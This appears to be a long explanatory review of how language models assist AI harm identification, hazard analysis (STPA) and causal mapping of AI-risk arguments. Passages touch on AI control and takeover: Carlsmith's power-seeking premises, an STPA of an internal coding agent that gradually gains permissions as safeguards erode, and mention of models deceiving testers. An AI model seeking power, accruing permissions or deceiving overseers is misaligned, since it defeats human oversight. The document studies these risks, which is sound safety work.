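| Applicants' personal data leaks | 1 |
| Applicants cannot contest a decision | 0 |
| Recruiters lose the skill of judging applications | 0 |
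| No match on the list | 2 |

Six of the eight statements match a reference harm, so precision is 75%. Together they match three of the five reference harms, so coverage is 60%. Neither figure means much alone, because a model can raise its precision by rewording the harm most likely to match, or raise its coverage by producing hundreds of statements.

Coverage also depends on how broad the headings are and how strictly someone judges a match. A reference list with only two headings, unfair decisions and privacy, would have given this model 100% coverage. Herdel and colleagues report coverage of 96%, because GPT-4's list included 72 of the 75 uses of face recognition that they had found in 97 research articles. But they matched loosely, for example by counting detecting fatigue in drivers as a match for detecting fatigue in general.

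### Instruction-trained models against models trained on news

The most detailed comparison of coverage is by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. For each of these 17,590 articles, GPT-3.5 wrote a neutral description of the technology and a separate summary of each negative impact, which produced 37,689 description-impact pairs. A topic-modelling program grouped the impacts into ten categories, which the researchers named.

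They used most of the pairs to fine-tune two base models, GPT-3 and the much smaller Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. They held back 514 pairs for testing. GPT-4, an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B, and the two fine-tuned models each wrote one negative impact for every description in those pairs. The table shows the percentage of each model's impacts in six of the ten categories.

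| Category | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, including disinformation | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Economic impacts | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| AI governance | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| AI-generated content | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
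| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Both fine-tuned models covered all ten categories, while the two instruction-trained models each missed two. GPT-4 never mentioned the difficulty of recognising AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous vehicles and drones. Mistral-7B-Instruct missed AI-generated content and AI governance. Given a description of driverless cars, both instruction-trained models wrote about drivers losing their jobs, whereas the fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote that the cars might cause more accidents.

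All the answers from the instruction-trained models described negative impacts, but 14.6% of the fine-tuned GPT-3's answers and 9.1% of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's did not. Some of these were neutral statements or benefits. Fine-tuning therefore improved coverage but somewhat reduced validity.

GPT-4's gaps are also less serious than they look. The two categories it missed made up only about 3% of the news sample. If GPT-4 wrote about a category once in 500 attempts on average, it would have a 36% chance of never mentioning it in 514 attempts. The researchers also asked for only one impact per description, so they measured each model's first idea. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o lacked variety mainly in its first ideas. A user who asked GPT-4 for ten harms from driverless cars would very probably have seen accidents on the list.

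The comparison also favours the fine-tuned models, because they were trained on the same kind of news summaries that supplied the reference categories. Some of what they learned is how journalists frame stories. For example, many of the statements under AI governance say that AI needs regulation, which is a policy view, not a harm. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that news coverage has its own biases. Their categories lack alienation and loss of agency, which appear in academic taxonomies, and they found very few mentions of threats to human existence.

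### What a reference list can't measure

A published taxonomy may be in the model's training text, so high coverage could mean only that the model remembers the list, not that it can work out harms from a description. The problem grows with each new model, because later training text can include more of the published taxonomies. A fairer test would use harms that first became public after the training cutoff, with web search switched off. When the prompt itself contains the categories, as in the whiteboard tool, coverage of them shows only that the model followed instructions.

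Another weakness is that identifying a harm nobody has listed does not raise coverage. In the hiring example, suppose one of the two unmatched statements was that applicants would pay coaches to help them write for the software, and the other was that the software would become jealous of applicants. The first is reasonable and the second is nonsense, but both lower precision equally and neither affects coverage. A model that only repeats the reference list gets a perfect score, even though its user learns nothing new.

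In the ExploreGen study, Herdel and colleagues searched three million paper abstracts and found no discussion of 16 of the uses GPT-4 had generated, such as identifying illegal loggers by their faces. The practitioners who took part judged all 16 realistic, though these uses would have counted as errors if checked only against the research literature.

Researchers can add to reference lists of harms by collecting examples from real events. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on using past incidents to evaluate new risks, describes BLIP, a tool that extracts and sorts the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) does similar extraction with a prompt that requires a model to summarise each negative impact in an article in one sentence, without inventing or interpreting details, and to return an empty list if the article describes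 none.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of harms by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They started with harms from existing taxonomies and checked them against 499 publicly reported incidents. Their final list has 41 harms, including one, "overburdening ecosystems", that they had not found in earlier work. A model that had suggested it sooner would have lost points for precision. Still, one new harm out of 41 suggests that existing taxonomies already cover most of what people report. Unreported harms are a bigger gap, because incident databases record single events and so tend to miss harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking.

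### Scenarios with and without a law

A one-line description of a harm leaves out how events unfold and what might prevent them. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write short stories instead, and used them to explore the effects of a law. They started with a taxonomy of 50 impacts of generative AI on news and information, grouped into ten themes and drawn from scenarios that people had written.

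The researchers first gave GPT-4 only the themes. Of ten stories about well-being, nine dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. They then named each of the 50 impacts and asked for three stories about each, set in the United States in 2029. In a second prompt for each story, they supplied the text of Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires transparency about certain AI systems and their output, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite the story as if the law were in force.

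Two of the researchers checked whether the stories were about the right impact, and found that they were for 39 of the 50 impacts. When asked for stories about physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia instead. It also failed to write suitable stories about discrimination, and the researchers suspect that its content restrictions were the cause. If so, safety training can leave unexpected gaps in a list of harms.

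That left 117 pairs of stories. The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States to rate three pairs each, so every pair had six raters. The scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Question | Original story | Change with the law |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| How plausible is the story? | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| How many people could it affect? | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific is the risk to vulnerable people? | 3.06 | −0.13 |

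Severity fell most for copyright problems, by 0.89, followed by loss of autonomy and harms to workers. It did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. It rose slightly only for media fatigue, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to process.

These numbers measure how people respond to GPT-4's account of the law, and GPT-4 decided how well the law worked. In one original story, an invented scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article about the scandal carries a label saying that AI produced it, and readers all pay attention to the fact-checks. A policymaker needs to know whether real readers would do so, and ratings of the story can't show that. The study also didn't have GPT-4 rewrite the stories under an irrelevant law, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from just asking for a version with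 a remedy in it.

The method is more useful for finding questions. In the story about the politician, for example, part of the argument depends on how the label affects readers, which an experiment could test. Barnett and colleagues propose using the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot programmes.

### Plausible, likely and severe

A harm is plausible if it could reasonably happen, given what people know about technology and society. It is likely if it will probably happen among a stated group of people over a stated period. It is severe if it would do great damage. A chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop is a likely harm but not a severe one. An automated dispatch system sending an ambulance to the wrong town would be a severe harm, but its likelihood depends on how the system works and what checks surround it.

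Raters can judge plausibility fairly well from a text, because they mainly need general knowledge and a coherent account. But nearly every harm passes. Allaham and Diakopoulos rated 99.4% of the impacts GPT-4 generated as very plausible, and none from any of the four models as implausible. A plausibility check can therefore remove nonsense, but it can't help a team choose among 100 sensible harms.

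Severity is harder to judge because short statements leave out the facts that matter. "Applicants may suffer financially" could mean losing a day's pay or a career. Reports of real events can also lack detail. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether an incident had done damage, they assumed the worst case, as with a chatbot that persuaded someone to have their dog put down. Raters can judge severity more easily when they know who is hurt, how badly and whether they can recover, but they may still weigh the same damage differently. For that reason, Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about letting software decide which harms to address first.

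Readers can't tell how likely a harm is from a generated description of it. Likelihood depends on how many people use a system, how often it fails and what happens after a failure, and the description contains no measurements of these things. Detail can also mislead readers about likelihood. A story in which a fake article damages a candidate, who then withdraws, can't be more probable than the damage alone, since it requires a further event, but it may feel more believable.

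## Guiding a model through formal hazard analysis

The tools for listing harms start from the people an AI product could hurt. Engineers who design aircraft, cars and power stations often start instead from the system's controller, human or machine, and ask how it could act unsafely. They use hazard analysis, working step by step through many small questions that are easy to turn into prompts.

### How STPA works

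System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. Older methods such as fault trees trace accidents to broken parts. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, for example when a correct warning reaches an operator too late.

A water heater can illustrate the four steps. The analyst starts by naming the losses, such as a person being scalded, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C, that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Here a controller sends an "enable" signal to a heater (a control action), and a thermometer sends the temperature back to the controller (feedback).

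In the third step, the analyst asks whether each control action could cause a hazard in any of four ways.

| Guide phrase | What happens to the heater | Could the water exceed 90°C? |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It stays off | No |
| Provided when it shouldn't be | It comes on when the water is already very hot | Yes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It comes on before cold water has entered the tank | Possibly |
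| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stays on after the water has reached the right temperature | Yes, if applied too long |

Each "yes" is an unsafe control action. In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the thermometer might read 20 degrees too low, so the controller keeps heating.

The work is simple, but there is a lot of it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe action for each control action would make 80 unsafe actions, and four types of scenario for each of those would make 320 scenarios.

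### Where a language model fits in

A language model can help with every step. It can suggest losses and hazards, draft a control structure from design documents, answer the guide-phrase questions, write scenarios, and group similar ones. Analysts often do the first two steps themselves because all the later steps depend on them.

The guide phrases make good prompts because they replace "What could go wrong?" with a narrow question about one action and one hazard. A model given the broad question tends to start with the most familiar ideas, whereas "stopped too soon" directs it to a case it might have skipped. A short program can also generate all the questions and show which ones are unanswered.

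### The water-heater experiment

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested this approach on a water heater like the one above, using ChatGPT when it still ran on a version of GPT-3. They described the heater in four short parts: its elements, the relationships between them, some assumptions, and the hazard. They called the hazard a "dangerous event" in case ChatGPT had learned other definitions of "hazard". They also told it there were no other dangerous events, because in early trials without that sentence it had brought up others, such as the water freezing.

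They then asked a separate question for each combination of control action, guide phrase and dangerous event. For example, they asked whether the controller could make the outgoing water exceed 90°C by sending the enable signal too early. They asked six questions about the simplest heater. Two more complex versions, with valves and a second feedback loop, brought the total to 78.

Diemert and Weber, who both had experience with STPA, separately labelled every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They then discussed their labels and could change them. After the discussion their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 out of 1.

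| Version of the heater | Questions | Useful words | Correct but not useful | Incorrect | Answers containing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 50% |
| Middle | 28 | 44% | 39% | 17% | 50% |
| Most complex | 44 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 66% |

Overall, 64% of the answers contained something useful and 59% contained an error, so some had both. For example, ChatGPT correctly said that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water. But it added that the valve has no effect on the water's temperature, which is wrong because incoming water can cool the tank.

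The answers got worse as the heater became more complex. That trend is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the study's statistical tests suggest. The tests treated every word as a separate observation, although words in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. There were also only six answers for the simplest heater. Even the most complex heater was far simpler than most real systems.

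The word counts may understate ChatGPT's value, since Diemert and Weber found that checking its explanations often gave them insights of their own. But they did not compare the results with those of analysts working without it, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT helps people find more hazards.

### More and less human involvement

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's hazard analyses with those of human experts. They chose two systems for which experts had already published STPA results: automatic emergency brakes in cars and software that manages electricity demand. They tried three ways of using ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions.

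| Human involvement | Result compared with the published analyses |
|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Found some new unsafe actions but missed some of the experts' |
| A request for each step, without reviewing the answers | Found all of the experts' and some new ones |
| A request for each step, with experts analysing each answer before writing the next request | Found all of the experts' and gave the best results overall |

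The last arrangement also took the most time and skill. Some of the improvement may have come from the experts' own knowledge. A fairer comparison would give another team of experts the same extra time without ChatGPT. The published analyses could also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

Unlike Diemert and Weber, Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity on the number or proportion of correct answers. Their simplest group had only five control actions, which makes a difference hard to detect. They also gave ChatGPT a different task, which was to list unsafe actions. Diemert and Weber asked whether a particular action could have a particular physical effect, and answering that probably depends more on understanding how the whole system behaves.

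Qi and colleagues also compared three prompts for each of 38 control actions. A prompt that spelled out STPA's categories raised the proportion of correct answers by 9 percentage points over a plain request. But with that prompt, ChatGPT correctly identified 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per control action than with a general prompt that told it to act as a safety expert and avoid repeating itself.

### Later models

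Raeisdanaei and colleagues built free software in which engineers do the first two steps of STPA and GPT-4o drafts the rest. GPT-4o receives the control structure as an image, along with the losses, the hazards and a few examples. The researchers tested the software on an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*, the standard guide to the method. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions GPT-4o drafted as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of its 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful, and none as incorrect.

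The score for scenarios is too high. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. The annotators rated all 22 as useful, but those scenarios would not help a team analysing aircraft brakes. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training.

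In another test, the model judged whether the hazard and loss in each of 75 pairs were linked. Its answers matched the handbook's on 66 pairs, and in the other nine it proposed a link that the handbook lacks. At least one of these omissions looks like an oversight, since the handbook doesn't link exposing a non-patient to radiation with injury to a non-patient. This task suits a model because an engineer can check each proposed link quickly.

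Models from 2026 still struggle with harder parts of hazard analysis. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on a related procedure from the car industry, using cases that certified engineers had already analysed. Every case involved a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, but the speed, weather, road and traffic varied. The models were very good at identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 on tracing how the malfunction would lead to danger in each situation.

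The models were also poor at grading risk, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. With a few examples in the prompt, they put 15% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that requires only ordinary quality management. That rose to 41% when they also had to write out their reasoning first.

### Turning STPA on the tool

A tool that helps with hazard analysis can itself cause harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to their own tool, a procedure they call meta-STPA. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer. One unsafe action is emailing a report before anyone has fixed its errors. The researchers derived 29 rules from the analysis. Twenty-one govern what the model writes, and eight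 govern the surrounding software, for example by requiring it to log every call to the model.

The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague requirements and unverified standards. If they find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send the report unless the engineer records a reason for overriding them.

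The writing rules seem to work. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations or skipping types of unsafe action. The rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. However, the researchers designed the scoring themselves, and no independent safety engineers rated the answers.

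There is less evidence that the tool can find its own weaknesses. When it analysed its own design, two Claude models together covered all eight software rules, and two weaker OpenAI models covered three. But the weaker pair covered six when the prompt contained no rules. A longer description of the tool, with no new components, raised coverage from three to eight. A keyword search measured coverage, so longer analyses had more chances to match.

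### Which AI risks have a control structure?

STPA suits an AI risk best when the analyst knows who controls what. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to an AI company's internal coding agent. Their control structure contains a safety team, the software engineers, the agent and the company's code. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the agent's abilities. One unsafe control action is shutting the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output. The safety team could do this because the approval procedure is slow or because the warning is stuck in a queue.

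A language model proposed scenarios for each unsafe action, and a separate model instance grouped them. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they present the results as candidates, not a complete list.

The analysis covered a generic company and used public documents. These were enough to identify plausible hazards, but confirming them requires someone with inside access to compare the diagram with a real company's controls. A company analysing its own product can make that comparison.

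Risks that involve a whole society are harder to fit into this kind of analysis. Suppose competition shortens safety testing across the industry. Nobody orders every company to test less or receives feedback from all of them. An analyst could draw a regulator at the top with an arrow to each company, but would then be assuming that the regulator has the power and information to control them, which may be the point in dispute. If people gradually lose skills because they rely on AI, it's even less clear which control action to examine.

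*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to classify ways that people could lose control of AI systems. It lists systems with no single controller, groups of AI agents, and AI that modifies itself as cases it has not fully addressed. Carlucci and colleagues analysed losses from the company's point of view and treated loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as losses to a larger system. STPA can still help with parts of a society-wide risk, such as a regulator's power to stop a particular release.

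### How a full table can miss the main hazard

A full table covers only the hazards and control actions that someone listed beforehand. In the water-heater table, a missing enable signal looks harmless because the only listed hazard is overheated water. But *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause fatal pneumonia, grow in lukewarm water. If the analyst leaves out that hazard, the analysis can miss a way for the heater to kill someone even if every answer in the table is correct. Telling ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events made its answers easier to rate, but also steered it away from identifying omissions like this.

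The control structure can have gaps too. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates a slot for every listed action, but the model writes the list and can leave actions out. On three hardware systems, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. More isn't necessarily better, but GPT-4o must have listed fewer actions or dismissed more of them as irrelevant. Checking for empty slots would not show which of GPT-4o's omissions mattered.

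Other hazards have no row because no single action is unsafe. Using a different method, Carlucci and colleagues described how the coding agent could gradually gain more permissions while staff removed alerts that had never caught anything and reviewers had more and more code to check. Each change might be reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once.

Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis is complete, because some failures come to light only through accidents. Siddique also argues that starting from an AI draft makes gaps harder to notice, since engineers spend most of their effort (60% to 70%, by an estimate rather than a measurement) checking what the draft contains. In Siddique's theory, engineers avoid much of the problem by doing their own analysis before they see the model's. Qi and colleagues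 got their best results when experts read ChatGPT's answers at every step, but they didn't test having the experts go first.

### Does a second model help?

A second model helps only to the extent that it catches hazards the first analyst missed:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards. If the assistant misses half of the hazards that the person misses, the figure rises to 10%. If it misses all of them, the figure is 20%, the same as for the person working alone.

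Two language models probably share more blind spots than a person and a model do, because their training overlaps. For example, in the self-analysis by Tetteh and colleagues' tool, Claude Opus 4.8 missed four of the 21 writing rules and Claude Sonnet 4 missed five. If their errors were unrelated, they would have missed about one rule in common on average (4 × 5 / 21), but they missed three in common. This is only one comparison, between two models from the same company.

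A second model can also grade the first one's answers. Wu and colleagues found that a model's grades correlated closely with those of certified engineers (0.81 to 0.95), but the model could compare each answer with an expert's. For a new AI risk, there is usually no expert answer to supply. Tetteh and colleagues gave a model only the definitions of their rules, and its agreement with the keyword search, corrected for chance, was 0.39, though the keyword search was itself unreliable.

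A model that receives a finished table can correct the rows, but it may never check the diagram behind them. It is better to give the second model the original documents and have it draw its own control structure. Carlucci and colleagues expect even human analysts to draw different structures from the same sources, so some differences will be matters of judgement. An engineer can still investigate each controller, action or hazard that appears in only one of the two analyses.

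## Turning written arguments about AI risk into causal diagrams

Hazard analysis works best on a system that someone can draw, but much of the writing about the largest AI risks describes no particular system. Instead, it describes a chain of developments, each of which would make the next more likely, that ends with people losing control. Drawing such an argument as a causal diagram makes it easier to see which steps the conclusion depends on. Researchers first did this by hand, and some now use language models for most of the reading and drawing.

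### Maps drawn by hand

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) describes the MTAIR project's plan to map debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The map would cover the main hypotheses, the "cruxes" (disagreements that lead people to different conclusions) and the links between them. The team built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The boxes in that diagram contained questions, such as whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, and the arrows ran from possible answers to the views those answers support.

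The team planned to draw the map before collecting probabilities from experts. By the time of its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), it had reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built initial software that could accept probability estimates.

Building the models by hand was slow because someone had to read each argument closely, decide what counted as a separate claim, find a number for each link and test which numbers mattered. Meyer (2025) tried to automate this work with language models in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimates from the team's reports and the complexity of the models that each hand-built model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. The models also went out of date quickly, and using them required specialist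 software that many of the experts concerned did not know.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One argument in the MTAIR software came from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

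| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
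| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The last figure is Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, and changing a single judgement can change it substantially. Raising either of the two 0.40s to 0.70 multiplies the estimate by 1.75, to 9%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

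These figures are best taken from Carlsmith's report, because Meyer's chapter gives two other lists. The main text gives 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which Meyer attributes to the MTAIR team's model. The footnotes give 0.65, 0.40, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95. The chapter puts the overall probability at about 5% both times, but the first list multiplies to 6.4% and the second to 4.5%.

Carlsmith also warned about the method. The product is a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises. He would have added a percentage point or two for that. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Many people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so arguments with more steps tend to get lower totals. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give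 more than 59% to a five-step argument, or more than 35% to the same argument in ten steps. Carlsmith tried a version with fewer premises as a check, but noted that merging steps can hide how many things have to happen.

There is more than one reasonable way to split up this argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, which are closely related but not identical. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith has no separate premise about this.

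### From prose to a nested map

Meyer's software, AMTAIR, uses GPT-4 or Claude to read a paper and write out its claims in Argdown, a plain-text notation for arguments. The final outcome goes on the top line and its causes go underneath, indented. The earlier example about competition and testing would look like this:

- Deployment of a flawed system
  - Shortened testing
    - Strong competitive pressure
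  - Strong competitive pressure

Competitive pressure appears twice because it has two arrows. The software recognises the repeated name and treats both lines as the same event.

*Argunauts* (2025), which announces a project to train models in argument analysis, describes Argdown as a notation for mapping debates and analysing their logic. In that usual use, an indented line is a reason to believe the line above, whereas Meyer made it a cause of the line above. A thermometer reading is a reason to believe that a room is hot, but it doesn't heat the room. Similarly, a paper might argue that AI systems are hard to control because some have deceived their testers. The deception is evidence of the difficulty, but a causal arrow from the deception to the difficulty would imply that preventing those incidents would make AI systems easier to control.

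In the first attempts, about half of the claims were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no visible connection to the paper, and repeated runs produced different maps. According to *Appendix L* of the thesis, one early prompt had the model look for causes instead of logical support and extract only explicit claims. This produced recognisable maps, but the model used different names for the same thing and did poorly on relationships that the text only implied.

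The prompt that worked better began with an explanation of what the maps were for, followed by instructions to list the outcomes, intermediate events and root causes, connect them, write the map and check it for loops. It also described the result as one possible interpretation, and comparing several extractions as a way to help find where a text is ambiguous.

Meyer also split the task in two, so that the model finishes the map before it works on any probabilities. A person can then add a missing arrow or fix a reversed one before the software generates questions from the map.

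### From links to numbers

An ordinary program, not the language model, generates the questions from the map. If every event either happens or doesn't, an event with k direct causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of causes happening or not. The competition example needs seven in total, which are the numbers used earlier.

AMTAIR also includes questions about the overall probability of each event and the probability that it does not happen. This makes 18 questions for a map of this shape, although seven answers determine the rest. The extra answers can contradict those seven.

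The language model then answers the questions. It can copy any number the author gives, and turn a phrase like "very likely" into a number such as 0.85. If the author says that one event is more likely than another, that limits which probabilities the model can choose. For numbers still missing, Meyer's rule is to assume as little as possible, which means 0.5 for a yes-or-no event when there is no other information. This is a strong claim about an event that the author may think very unlikely, although Meyer calls it conservative.

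Finally, standard software assembles the Bayesian network, calculates with it and draws it on a web page. Each box is coloured on a scale from red (improbable) to green (probable), and clicking it shows its probabilities. Meyer estimates that exact calculation is practical for up to about 30 or 40 events, depending on how many links they have.

### What came out of Carlsmith's report

Meyer's network for Carlsmith's report has 23 claims and 29 links. A network of that size needs at least 59 separate probabilities, but Carlsmith gives only six, one for each premise. The software generated more than 100 questions, some of them redundant, and the language model inferred values where Carlsmith had given none.

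In the part about deployment, for example, the model gave a 90% chance that companies deploy a possibly misaligned system if incentives are strong and the system deceives them, and 75% if incentives are strong but there is no deception. With weak incentives, the figures were 60% with deception and 30% without. These numbers are plausible, and they usefully separate the effects of incentives and deception, which Carlsmith discusses at length. But he never gave them, and a reader who sees them in a diagram of his argument could easily think he did.

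The network's probabilities are also inconsistent. It lists a 0.05 probability of existential catastrophe, which matches Carlsmith's estimate. But it gives the disempowerment of humanity a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if that happens and zero otherwise. Those figures imply a probability of catastrophe of 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, four times Carlsmith's estimate. The mistake probably comes from stopping the multiplication too early, since 0.208 is the product of the probabilities of his first three premises. The product for the first five is 0.054.

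Meyer's practice example, which has only three events (rain, a sprinkler and wet grass), has a smaller version of the same problem. The probability of rain is 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 when it rains and 0.4 when it doesn't. The overall probability that the sprinkler runs should therefore be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. Meyer's table lists 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, so the two values appear to be swapped.

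A short program could catch both errors by recalculating every overall probability from the conditional ones. Meyer notes that the format would let a future version detect inconsistencies. The same mistake would be much harder to find in an argument written as prose than in one written as a network.

### Two people map the same paper

To find out how much two readers would agree, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who both have experience in formal logic and argument analysis, to make maps by hand. They worked separately on Carlsmith's report and on a paper that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published in 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which argues that existing kinds of AI could make other catastrophes more likely. Meyer gives more detail about the second paper.

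For example, AI could distort political decisions, and bad political decisions could worsen the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate catastrophe. On the map, compromised decision-making has an arrow to each of these risks, so the three would tend to get worse together.

Meyer reports that the two people agreed almost perfectly on the main risks and their links to AI. They agreed much less about probabilities, and some of their estimates differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper contains few numbers, so they had to interpret statements such as that AI "may intensify cyber warfare". Meyer thinks reasonable readers could take that to mean a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A 30-point change in the probability of one of Carlsmith's premises moved his total from 5% to 9%.

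*Appendix M* reports lower agreement on structure. The two people's maps overlapped by roughly 85% on the main causal links and about 70% on the claims, and the correlation between their probabilities was about 0.6. *Appendix N* prints the map of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper twice, with almost identical wording, no probabilities and no indication of who made which version, so readers can't check the agreement. Two people and two papers are also too few to establish how often readers agree in general.

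### How accurate is the software?

The experiment with two people mainly measured how clear the papers are. Testing AMTAIR would require comparing its maps with the two people's maps. For Carlsmith's report, Meyer says the software found the main causal chain and that its probabilities fell within the range of the experts' interpretations, but gives no scores for the comparison.

Meyer leaves full validation to future work and suggests that the software could be useful if it got perhaps 70% to 80% of the structure right. That range is a threshold for usefulness, not a measured accuracy. *Appendix M* does list a score of about 0.75 to 0.80 for well-structured arguments, on a measure that combines precision and coverage, but it doesn't describe the test texts or give their number. The main text describes only preliminary checks, and the chapter *Conclusion* also calls the validation preliminary.

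The difference in speed is large, even if the exact figures are uncertain. The two people each took four to six hours on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper. Meyer says in the main text that AMTAIR processed it in under two minutes, but presents the same figure as a prediction in *Appendix N*. Neither figure includes checking the result, which could take hours for a map with 100 probabilities.

Extraction is fast enough that a user can generate ten diagrams from the same paper and look for arrows that appear in only some of them. These arrows mark places where the text is ambiguous or the model's output is unreliable, and the user can check the paper to find out which. An arrow that appears every time may still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

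### What gets lost in translation

Unstated assumptions cause much of the difficulty. Authors writing for specialists don't explain what everyone in the field already knows, so they may leave out a necessary step. A model will leave a gap in the diagram if it sticks to the text, but may add an assumption the author rejects if it tries to fill the gap. Meyer gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might make AI safe, but that technical solutions may not be enough because economic incentives favour capability over safety. The software might record one claim about technical methods and another about incentives without recording that the second undermines the first.

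Vague words are a problem for people too. Meyer notes that "significant" might mean 10% in one context and 60% in another. Even small differences compound in a long argument. If an author calls each of five steps "likely", reading the word as 0.7 gives the conclusion a probability of 17%, while reading it as 0.8 gives 33%. Recording a range for each step is more accurate than choosing one number, but the range for the conclusion may be too wide to help much.

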